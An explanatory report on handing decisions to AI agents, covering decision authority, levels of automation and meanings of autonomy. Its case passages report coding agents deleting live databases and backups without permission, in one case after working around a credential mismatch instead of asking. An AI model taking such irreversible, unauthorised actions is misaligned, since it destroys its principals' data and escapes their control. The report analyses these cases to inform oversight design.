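# Allocating decisions between people and autonomous machines, and what the term "autonomous agent" assumes

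## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

People hand a decision to a machine when they let its output settle a matter that a person would otherwise have to settle. Banks do this when they use software to decline card payments, and people do it when they use a spam filter. The newest machines of this sort are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model (software that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own) and equipped with tools to search files, run commands and change records. People disagree about which decisions may be handed over at all. They also disagree about whether the phrase "autonomous agent", which engineers and companies use for such machines, assumes something about them that nobody has argued for.

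A chat program returns text, and a person then decides what to do with it. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), this changes once a model also receives tools and authority. An agent that restarts a service or edits an incident record takes part in controlling a system, even if the user still types into a chat window. The paper raises the fairly mundane concern that the quickest available action may not serve the institution that assigned the task.

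### Behaviour and action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes kinds of activity using examples like a fire burning a log, ants building a nest, a cat stalking a bird, and a person knitting a sweater. The ants and the cat act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition that goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle also separates the knitter from the ants and the cat, because people knit intentionally, as an exercise of reason.

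Michael Decker, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, distinguishes action from behaviour in a way that suits questions about machines. In *Entscheidungen und Verantwortung im OP der Zukunft* (2021), a talk on robots in the operating theatre, he explains that acting requires someone to set an end (a state of affairs they want to bring about) and use means to reach it. Other people can then attribute the action to that person, along with responsibility for it and its consequences. In practice the person must also be able to justify the action by reference to its end. Behaviour lacks this structure, as when a sleeper's arm jerks up because somebody tickles him. A pupil who raises her arm to ask a question is acting, and she can tell the teacher why she raised it.

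The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of intentional action on the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason. In her best-known example, from 1957, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water to a house. The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there because he thinks this will bring world peace. If he had replied that he wasn't aware of pumping any water, then he wasn't pumping it intentionally, even though his arm movements were pumping it.

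Each answer in the chain gives the end that the previous step was a means to. Pumping is the end of the arm movements and also a means of poisoning the household, so "end" and "means" describe a step's position in the chain, and the same step can be both. A manager who sets the goal and leaves "only the means" to the software therefore also leaves it every intermediate goal.

Decker's line is strict, and there are reasons to doubt it falls in quite the right place. A cat creeping up on a bird seems to be using means to an end, though nobody asks the cat for a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* covers even broader views, including one that counts bacteria as minimal agents because they regulate their exchange with their surroundings to stay alive. It also covers philosophers who think a person can start an action for no reason at all. Habit also raises doubts,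 because experienced drivers and jazz musicians respond to what is in front of them without deliberating, although defenders of the standard account reply that such skills usually serve some longer-term plan.

These cases suggest that the ability to choose means to an end is different from the ability to justify what one does. Adults usually have both, so we rarely need to distinguish the two in people, but we do in machines. Route-planning software chooses means to a given end better than most drivers, yet no driver who ends up in a traffic jam thinks the software owes him a justification.

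### Deciding and delegating

To decide is to settle a question about what to do. The philosopher Alfred Mele treats a decision as the forming of an intention. Someone who wonders whether to take a job, and intends to settle the question, does so by coming to intend one thing or the other. On that account, only something with intentions can decide. Engineers use the word more loosely, to mean that a machine's output determines which of several possible things happens. A card-payment system clearly decides in this sense when it approves or declines a payment. Accepting this leaves open whether the system also decides in Mele's sense, and much confusion comes from switching between the two.

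Delegating a decision means handing it over while keeping the right to set its limits, overrule it or take it back. Research on AI agents often uses a thinner definition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. The paper also distinguishes AI agents from older automation because they work from vague, under-specified instructions in ordinary language. A person or machine told to "sort out the login problem" has to work out almost everything the task involves, whereas a pocket calculator has nothing to interpret.

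In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts and passing them on. It also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. It requires monitoring too, and some match between the task and the abilities of whoever receives it. They describe tasks along a long list of dimensions, of which reversibility is probably the easiest to grasp. They want tighter limits on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email outside the company, executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. At the far end of their scale are fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people will ever choose to permit this.

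Authority, in the sense of permissions and passwords, passes to a machine as soon as an administrator changes a setting, but it is much less clear that accountability can pass in the same way. *Accountability Asymmetry* contrasts the machine with a scientist, who knows that what she does now can affect her own future and so takes more care before anything has gone wrong. When an AI system makes a mistake, people respond by changing things around it: they investigate, withdraw permissions and rewrite instructions. This argument is about incentives, and a designer might partly answer it by training the system to be cautious. It still gives a reason to check, whenever someone talks about handing over "responsibility", whether the machine has actually taken any on.

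### "Agent" in AI research

In commerce and law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else, as an attorney does for a client. In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and most writers mean intentional action. AI researchers borrowed the word and have never agreed on what it means. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions. The oldest, from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition describes a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires autonomous action in the service of the system's "design objectives", which are presumably the designer's. These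 last two definitions seem to differ sharply on whose goals the system serves, though the difference is easy to miss.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy in an AI agent as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Their account does not require mental states like those of human beings. A robot can cross a room and carry out complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

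*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still finds no widely accepted definition of an agent, and quotes two leading companies that stress different things. OpenAI emphasizes the user, describing agents that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes who chooses the means, describing language models that direct their own processes, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". A program that calls a single tool and one that pursues an objective over many steps can both be called agents. This ambiguity has practical consequences, since Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

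In AI, definitions of "agent" share the idea of a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. This leaves open whether "goals", "choosing" and "own" mean what they mean when we speak about people. Philosophers who ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour see no obvious obstacle to calling such systems agents in the full sense, but those who require real internal states of the right kind think it far from obvious that these systems qualify.

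### Two cases

Consider two invented cases.

In the first, a software company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its booking service. The agent can read the code and run tests and commands. It also has a password that lets it change the live database of customer records. The engineer has described the fault but not how to fix it. She can require the agent to ask before every change, or let it work through the night and look at the result in the morning.

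In the second example, a benefits office pays monthly support to households and runs a system that compares claimants' files with other records, picks out payments that look unjustified, and can stop them. The office can have a caseworker sign each stop before it takes effect, or it can let the system stop payments directly and deal with complaints afterwards. Parliament has set the goal, which is to pay the people who are entitled and nobody else. A woman whose payment is stopped will want to know the reason, not just that the system made the decision.

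The cases differ in how easily mistakes can be found and corrected, and in who chose the arrangement. An engineer can test whether the fault has gone, and a good backup may undo a bad change. Entitlement to a benefit often depends on how someone interprets a rule or a claimant's circumstances, and a payment that arrives two months late does not recover a flat the claimant lost while waiting. The company bears much of the loss if things go wrong, though its customers bear some. It also chose to use its agent, but the claimant had no say in the office's arrangements.

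The database case has already happened, more or less as described. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups without asking for confirmation. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it had acted "entirely on its own initiative". When he asked for an explanation, the agent produced a text listing the safety rules it had broken and acknowledging that he had never asked for a deletion. Crane confirmed two days after the incident that the data had been recovered.

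Many of Decker's marks of action seem to be present, including an end (fixing the mismatch), a means, and even a text in the form of an answer to "Why?". But a language model produces fluent explanations whenever someone asks for one, and the text alone does not show that anything in it explains the deletion. Crane's phrase about initiative assumes something that a philosopher would want an argument for.

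In a similar accident a month earlier, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code when the tool destroyed the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data, which he later restored. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev blamed himself for relying on the agent too much and for letting it carry out the whole process of making the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped it. Claude Code lets users specify which actions need their permission, but some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more, partly because it saves time.

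### Where the question came from

Concern about the word "autonomous" predates language models. It comes partly from German technology assessment, a field that studies the consequences of new technologies, often for parliaments and ministries. In 2001 a study group on robotics published its results in the book *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker and Gilsbach, 2001). The group defined robots, in the English wording of *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, as complex sensorimotor machines "that extend the human capability to act". This definition treats the human as the one who acts. The group also distinguished the technical autonomy of machines from the autonomy of persons, and recommended that people continue to set the goals.

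Eleven years later Decker and the philosopher Mathias Gutmann edited *Robo- and Informationethics*, a volume that grew out of a symposium in Karlsruhe on the limits of human self-substitution, meaning the replacement of human abilities by technical ones. In their introduction, Decker and Gutmann (2012) ask whether terms such as "autonomous systems" and "artificial moral agents" properly characterise the devices or are only metaphors. Metaphors do no harm as long as nobody draws conclusions from the literal meaning. People call a malicious program a virus, for example, without concluding that a doctor could treat it. Decker and Gutmann hold that the question about terms has to come before the normative ones, because what people ought to do with a device depends partly on its status, for instance on whether it counts as an "artificial person".

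It may not be strictly necessary to settle what "autonomous" means before allocating decisions. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by how serious, how reversible and how easy to check they are, and a company could use their scheme to restrict its coding agent without defining the term. Practical questions have kept arising in any case. acatech's *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans* (2023) summarises a 2023 public event at which Decker asked whether doctors must now justify departing from an AI tool's recommendation, and whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable when a self-driving car crashes.

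The doctor's predicament connects the question of which decisions to hand over with the question of what "autonomous agent" assumes. If doctors must justify departing from the tool, the tool has some standing in the decision. A good record of accuracy might be enough to justify that standing. But if "autonomous agent" implies that a machine has reasons of its own, the machine can seem to deserve that standing whatever its record, because it looks like a colleague with a judgement to contribute and so a claim to decide. It also looks like something that can be blamed, which would be convenient for a benefits office that wanted to avoid responsibility for stopping the wrong payments.

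Even if machines have reasons for what they do, it doesn't strictly follow that they have the right to decide or that they can be blamed. A junior clerk has reasons for what she does but no right to stop anyone's benefits. Two football captains can agree to let a coin decide who kicks off, even though a coin has no reasons. Small children also act for reasons, and adults do not hold them fully to blame. The inference is still tempting, and anyone who wants to resist it has to explain what reasons are, whether machines have them, and what gives anyone the right to decide.

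## Decision authority: who has the right to decide and who in fact decides

Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a question so that others act on the answer. A football referee has it during a match. If she wrongly rules a goal offside and there is no video review, the goal does not count. A spectator with a better view is more able to judge the offside, and a shouting crowd may influence her decision, but neither has the right to make it. Her assistant's raised flag is advice, which she may ignore.

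Herbert Simon (1951) defined a boss as having authority over a worker if the worker permits her to select what he does. The worker normally permits this only within limits, which Simon called his "area of acceptance". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes this definition and points out that authority can also come from ownership, contract, custom or law. The benefits office's authority over the woman whose payment stops comes from law, not from her permission.

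Software administrators use the word "permission" for both ability and authority, so the two are easy to confuse. The engineer's coding agent has a password to the live database, so it can delete every customer record, but nobody has given it the right to do so. When a machine's output settles a matter, its authority usually comes from a person or institution. A bank withholds the claimant's money because the office has a legal right to stop the payment and has arranged for others to treat the system's output as the office's own answer.

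### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

Aghion and Tirole argue that who in fact decides depends on who has the information. In their model, a principal has formal authority and can always overrule her subordinate. They face several projects that look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be a disaster for her. If she has investigated, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has investigated, he proposes his favourite and she does best to accept it, because it benefits her on average and choosing blindly could be much worse. In that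 case the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

Her expected payoff is

$$E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $E$ is the probability that she learns the facts, $g(E)$ is what the effort costs her, and $B$ is her profit from the project she likes best. The probability that the subordinate learns the facts is $e$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $B$ that she can expect from his favourite. Raising $E$ therefore gains her $B(1-e\alpha)$ per unit of probability, less the extra effort.

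Consider a hypothetical manager who signs whatever a system proposes. If the system finds out what it needs to know 90% of the time, and its proposals are worth 80% as much as the best choice, each unit of checking gains her 0.28$B$. If those figures rise to 99% and 95%, the gain falls to about 0.06$B$. As the system improves, a busy manager therefore has less reason to check its proposals, and she loses more of her real authority.

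A caseworker who rarely checks the system's proposals isn't necessarily lazy. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. They also note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A caseworker who first opens a file after the system has recommended stopping the payment is in much the same position. She also learns $\alpha$ mainly by checking. If she believes the system's proposals are worth 95% of the best choice when they are worth 60%, she will check too rarely to discover her mistake.

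The model fits software imperfectly. Its subordinate has his own interests, such as perks or a career. A payment-checking program presumably has none, although its proposals can still diverge from what Parliament wanted if, say, its makers built it to maximise the money recovered. The model's main argument for giving away formal authority is that a subordinate who can't be overruled will work harder to inform himself. A program doesn't need to be motivated in this way, so the case for giving it the final word must rest on something else, perhaps the time it saves. It's also not obvious that the program holds the real authority. If the vendor's engineers chose the score above which a payment counts as suspicious, they hold much of that authority.

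### The parts of a decision

The person who signs off on a decision usually does so near the end of a process, when other people or machines may already have settled most of the matter. The German handbook article *Autonomie* (Gottschalk-Mazouz, 2019) divides a task into monitoring, forming options, selecting one and carrying it out. A machine can do each part more or less independently.

In the benefits office, monitoring means comparing claimants' files with other records. The options for a doubtful file might be to stop the payment, reduce it, ask for documents or do nothing. Suppose the system does the monitoring and a caseworker signs every order to stop a payment. She sees only the files the system has picked out, so the system alone decides whom to suspect and which payments to leave untouched, even though a person appears to make every decision.

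Performance depends on which part of the work goes to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated control task, dividing the work with a computer in different ways. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well when it failed.

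### Levels and roles

Engineers have long tried to grade such arrangements on a single scale. The best-known attempt is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything until they hand the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer helps to work out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its selection if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person enough warning to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the person what it did at level 7, tells them on request at level 8, and tells them at level 9 only if it determines that they should know. At level 10 it also determines whether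 to do the job at all.

The scale combines in a single ranking who selects an action, who carries it out and who finds out afterwards. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each can have its own level of automation, so a system that gathers data entirely by itself may still leave the selection to a person.

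*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's level of autonomy by the role left to the user. An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over any piece of work at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback on work that the agent plans and leads, and may have no direct way of taking control. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it cannot resolve an obstacle, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the choice among these roles as a design decision. A highly capable agent can work under an operator, and a rather poor one can run unattended if its task is simple enough.

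They put coding agents such as SWE-agent and Devin at the approver level. The engineer with the faulty booking service can choose between two arrangements, compared below.

| | Agent asks before every change | Agent works through the night |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Agent reads code and test results | Agent reads code and test results |
| Forming options | Agent | Agent |
| Selecting | Agent proposes, engineer accepts or refuses | Agent |
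| Carrying out | Agent, once she accepts | Agent; she looks at the result in the morning |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 7, or 8 if she has to ask what it did |
| Feng and colleagues | Approver, or consultant if she can redirect the plan | Approver if the agent stops at obstacles, otherwise observer |

The top two rows are identical. An engineer who insists on approving every change still chooses from the problems the agent has detected and the options it has generated. If the fault is in a file the agent never opened, her approvals won't help her find it.

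An agent's assigned level of autonomy may also differ from how it behaves. The PocketOS accident began with a credential mismatch, nearly a textbook case of an obstacle that should make an approver-level agent turn to the user. The agent instead looked for its own way around it, which is how Feng and colleagues describe agents at the observer level. They also note that a designer can tell an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.

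These levels also leave out whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five roles and adds a separate scale for the reach of an agent's tools. Whether a person must approve an action depends on how the workflow is designed, while reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to roll back. Renaming a file and deleting a database both count as level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if a person approves them first. An engineer would do better to check whether the database is backed up before considering the level.

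The approver may not be a person. For Feng and colleagues, the "user" may be another AI system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a different five-level scheme, whose middle level requires "human approval or equivalent external confirmation" before a consequential action. A company could therefore truthfully report that every change had an approver even if no person had looked at any of them. The scheme's top level covers agents that pass some of their authority on to subordinate agents, which Sheridan and Verplank's list does not include.

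### Veto, override and taking authority back

Someone who delegates a decision keeps certain rights over it, which are easy to confuse. A veto blocks a choice before it takes effect and leaves open what happens instead. An override replaces the choice with a different one. Revocation withdraws the authority from then on but does not undo what has already happened. A person who relinquishes authority keeps no right to take it back. In economics, "delegation" can mean what this report calls relinquishment. Aghion and Tirole use it for cases where the principal can no longer overrule the subordinate, who may hold an irrevocable right to make the decision.

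Each of these rights is of little use without the means to exercise it. A veto requires notice and time, and an engineer who is asleep during a nine-second deletion has neither. Revocation requires somebody who can change the passwords. An override requires working controls, and even these can be awkward. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT built a remote manipulator whose operator could take over from the computer in the middle of a task. They had to deal with the operator's control arm and the machine's arm often being in different positions at that moment. Gottschalk-Mazouz wants autonomous systems to allow manual override and to be able to tell people whose instructions they are carrying out. Without that information, a bystander who wants to object may not know whom to call.

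A person may have the right to override a car's automation even when safety does not depend on her doing so. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the usual levels of driving automation. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) distinguishes level 3 from level 4 mainly by whether a person or the car must handle the situation when the automation cannot continue, rather than by driving skill. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state with no human available, even if its passenger is allowed to take the wheel.

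### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) proposes that an agent is autonomous only when no operative mandate exists. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a person or organisation, including its goals, limits and duration. The person or organisation creates the mandate by authorising the agent and retains the right to revoke it. While the mandate is in force, the agent is delegated, however long it runs without help.

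By this definition, most "autonomous" cars are delegated, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A coding agent that works for a developer is also delegated. Dias Ferreira calls a thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent, because its setting counts as a minimal mandate but it isn't an agent in his sense. His example of an autonomous agent is one that learns a game by playing against itself.

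The definition distinguishes retained authority from the origin of an agent's goals and from ownership of the agent, which people often confuse with it. An agent is autonomous if its maker wrote all its goals and then gave up authority over them, but not if it sets its own goals under a revocable mandate. Someone may also own an autonomous agent, keep its server running and be able to shut it down without having authority over what it does. Shutting an agent down ends its operation, whereas revoking its mandate ends its right to act for a particular principal. Different parties may hold these two powers, for instance when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf.

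*Defining AI-Native Systems* describes the same cars but gives them the opposite label. It calls a level 4 car fully autonomous within the roads and weather that people have set for it, and adds that people choose the destination at every level: "full self-driving never meant the car chooses your errands". Both accounts agree on what the car does and who picks the destination, and differ only on whether to call it autonomous.

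Dias Ferreira's usage has the advantage of blocking some bad inferences. Suppose a company dissolves, nobody takes over its mandates, and a forgotten server keeps one of its agents running. The agent goes from delegated to autonomous although its code has not changed. Autonomy in this sense is a relation between an agent and other parties, so the label doesn't imply that the agent has reasons of its own or deserves a say. The disadvantage is that this usage departs far from the ordinary one. An engineer who knows who sent a warehouse robot still calls it autonomous, because she means that it finds its way without a driver.

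A more serious worry is that the test concerns only formal authority. A firm may keep an undisputed right to revoke its agent's mandate after the last employee who understood the agent's work has left. That agent still counts as delegated, just like an agent whose user reads every change it makes. Dias Ferreira sees part of this problem. He writes that principals observe only traces of what an agent does, and he gives a separate measure for how far its conduct departs from what the mandate would favour. But then the classification alone is rather weak evidence of who controls the outcome, and to learn that we still have to ask who has the information.

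### A hand that refuses

In all these schemes a person supervises a machine. Decker, in a chapter of Gless and Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), describes a case in which the machine stops the person. A man wears a prosthetic hand that picks up signals from his muscles or nerves and has learned to carry out what he intends. He wants to smash the glass of a bus stop for fun. The hand's software classes the glass as something society wants to protect, and the hand does not move. On another day he is trapped in a bus and has to break a window to get out. The software classes the window the same way, and again the hand does not move. Decker thinks the first refusal was correct and the second was wrong. He compares the first to a car that keeps a safe distance although its driver wants to get closer, and asks whether a wearer would accept a prosthesis that can overrule him.

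The man notices the glass, thinks of breaking it and decides to do so. He leaves only the execution to the hand, so most scales of automation would place the hand near the bottom. Yet the hand vetoes his decision, because it blocks the action he chose without substituting another. Sheridan and Verplank allow for a person stopping a computer, but they have no level at which a computer stops a person.

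The case also complicates the link between information and real authority. The man on the bus is the informed party, since he knows why he has to get out. In Aghion and Tirole's model that would be enough to give him control, because an informed principal does what she prefers. But he can act only through the hand, and it does not do what he wants. Effective control can evidently come from carrying out the last step as well as from knowing the facts. A payment system has this kind of control when it does not release money for a claim that a caseworker has found valid.

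Whether the hand judged correctly is a separate question from whether anyone had the right to give it a veto. Its correct refusal at the bus stop does not show that the maker was entitled to install the veto. If a legislature had required such vetoes after proper debate, the veto might be legitimate, but the refusal in the bus would still be a terrible mistake. Classifying the hand as autonomous or not does not help much either. By Dias Ferreira's test it is not autonomous, because it works under a mandate, but that mandate seems to come from both the wearer, who wants a hand, and whoever wants the glass protected.

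Designers could let the wearer override the refusal. That would save him in the bus, but it would also let him smash the bus stop, so the veto would become a warning he can dismiss. They could instead keep the veto and try to make the software better at recognising emergencies, but then his escape would depend on whether they had anticipated his. He could also revoke the hand's authority by switching it off or taking it off, but then he couldn't use that hand to break the window.

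## Three meanings of autonomy: technical, personal and moral

The prosthetic hand in Decker's example works without help from its wearer but follows a rule that somebody else wrote. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on what the word means. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and it was first a political term. According to *Autonomie*, Greek city-states used it to claim the right to govern themselves, against both domestic tyrants and foreign powers. The claim had limits, because the rules of an alliance could take precedence over a city's own. Philosophers later applied the word to persons, and engineers applied it to machines.

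*Robotik*, published by a German study group in 2001, sorts these uses into three levels, which Decker quotes in his talk on operating theatres. The first, technical autonomy, is complex automation with degrees of freedom that engineers have built in so that a machine can steer itself and act within a certain space. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way round a chair has this kind of autonomy.

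The second level is personal autonomy, which the group regards as autonomy proper. Persons can take up attitudes and act spontaneously, in ways that are in principle unpredictable. They do so in the space of reasons, which is roughly the practice of justifying and challenging what people say and do. Their reasons need not be moral or especially sensible. Someone who gives up a secure job to sail round the world may be foolish and still autonomous. The group's typical case is a life plan, which it describes in terms of second-order wishes, or wishes about what to wish for.

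The third level is an ideal, which the group defines as people acting on moral grounds alone, so that under ideal conditions all their actions would fit together into a single whole. Immanuel Kant held that people are morally free when they bind themselves to principles they could want everyone to follow. His "realm of ends", one of the group's two models, is an imagined community whose members all make such laws for themselves and one another, and never treat anyone merely as a means. The other model is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's social contract, under which citizens obey laws they have given themselves.

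Nobody lives at the third level all the time, so it helps to distinguish the ideal from the capacity. *Autonomie* describes moral autonomy as the ability to place one's decisions under moral rules because one sees that they are right. A plumber who declares untraceable cash income because she thinks cheating is wrong is using that ability, even if she doesn't always use it.

The definitions give no reason to think that a machine with enough technical autonomy would eventually gain personal autonomy, although numbering the levels suggests such a progression. A robot arm with seven joints has more degrees of freedom than one with six, but it is no closer to having a plan for its life. Unpredictability is also a poor mark of personal autonomy. A woman is hardly less autonomous because her friends can predict that she will keep her promise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made moves that professional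 players first took for mistakes, as Decker recalls, but nobody concluded that it had personal autonomy.

### Strong and weak autonomy

Decker also makes a simpler distinction between strong and weak autonomy. A strongly autonomous being can make laws for itself and follows them of its own free will. This requires having its own interests and being able to set its own ends. A weakly autonomous system follows existing rules, which it does not choose or agree to in any moral sense. It calculates the best and most economical response from given preferences and the available data, then initiates it.

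Decker thinks strong autonomy is undesirable in a machine. A device with its own interests would pursue them and eventually refuse to do its job. It would then no longer be a means to its user's ends, which is what people build devices to be.

Somebody who sees a machine refuse an instruction can't infer from that alone that it has interests. The prosthetic hand refuses its wearer by applying a rule about protected property that its makers gave it, which is weak autonomy. Decker also has to explain why people, who have strong autonomy, make such useful employees. A gardener has her own interests and still prunes the hedge, but she does it under an agreement, for pay, and can leave. Decker's reason probably works best for machines that people want to use without owing them such terms. It is a reason against building a machine with strong autonomy, and it leaves open whether anyone could build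 one.

### What engineers mean by it

Definitions of technical autonomy vary a good deal. Niels Gottschalk-Mazouz, who wrote *Autonomie*, sorts them into three groups.

Under some definitions, a machine is autonomous if it works unaided, which can mean running without an outside supply of energy or material, moving without guidance, or finishing a task without its user stepping in. A 1986 definition covers mobile robots that "are not teleoperated but plan and execute their own actions".

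Other features of technical autonomy concern how a system relates to its surroundings. The system's next action depends only on its internal states, including what its sensors register. It can do the same job in different situations and different jobs in the same situation. Gottschalk-Mazouz summarises these features as inner control, adaptivity and flexibility.

Under the remaining definitions, a system is autonomous if it can surprise people, because it learns, behaves in ways that nobody explicitly specified when building it, or has internal states and regularities that people do not know about.

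A machine can satisfy one group of definitions and fail another. A factory robot that welds the same seam all day works without supervision, but it is inflexible and predictable. Gottschalk-Mazouz therefore gives claims of technical autonomy the general form "x is autonomous in respects a under conditions b". The respects can be positive (it plans its own route) or negative (nobody steers it). People normally leave the conditions unstated.

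For the coding agent that has to repair the booking service, x is the agent together with its tools and permissions, since a language model without them could not open a file. The respects are finding the fault, choosing which tests to run and editing the code, all without the engineer's help. The conditions include a working password, tests that reveal the fault, enough paid computing time to finish, and no colleague changing the same code overnight. The agent is not autonomous in other respects, since it depends on a data centre for power and the engineer chose the job.

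The full claim is less impressive than "the agent is autonomous", but it is much easier to check and helps identify where the agent might fail. In the PocketOS accident, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, which meant that a condition people tend to leave unstated had failed. Evidence that an agent handles routine work well when its credentials are in order does little to predict what it will do when they aren't.

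In the schema, technical autonomy is a relation that depends on how the system exchanges things with its surroundings, who can control or program it, and what its users, designers and others know about it. This knowledge matters most for surprise, since a program can surprise its user without surprising its designer, and can stop surprising anyone once people have studied it long enough. It is then less autonomous in that respect, although nobody has altered it.

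### How independently agents worked in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much their agents do alone, and these too are claims about autonomy in particular respects and under particular conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they still perform unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates for tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

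The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the agent stayed the same, and this effect can't be separated from improvements in the agent using these figures.

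OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Anthropic proposed its own measure of how much AI development AI performs in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. None of the measured work reached the scale's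 higher level, which is for work with no human involvement, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. In late 2025 and early 2026, these stretches of work were usually short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. Anthropic acknowledges that time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous.

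New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, perhaps because they had stopped checking each step and started watching for problems. The longest runs did not suddenly lengthen when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust accounts for some of the increase in run length. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and also depends on the user and the product. This is close to Gottschalk-Mazouz's schema, but Anthropic based its conclusion on usage data.

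On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. If autonomy means working unaided, each question makes the agent less autonomous. Yet an agent that stops when it lacks information seems more capable than one that continues without it, and Anthropic remarks in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense "itself a form of agency". A more capable agent may therefore score lower on autonomy when it is measured this way.

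### What makes a person's choices her own

These measures don't cover whose aims the work serves, which is where most accounts of personal autonomy begin. Gottschalk-Mazouz breaks human autonomy down into the abilities to find something out about oneself, evaluate it, and change it if necessary. For example, a smoker notices that she lights a cigarette after every phone call, decides she would rather not, and stops. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an evaluation her own rather than just something that happens in her mind.

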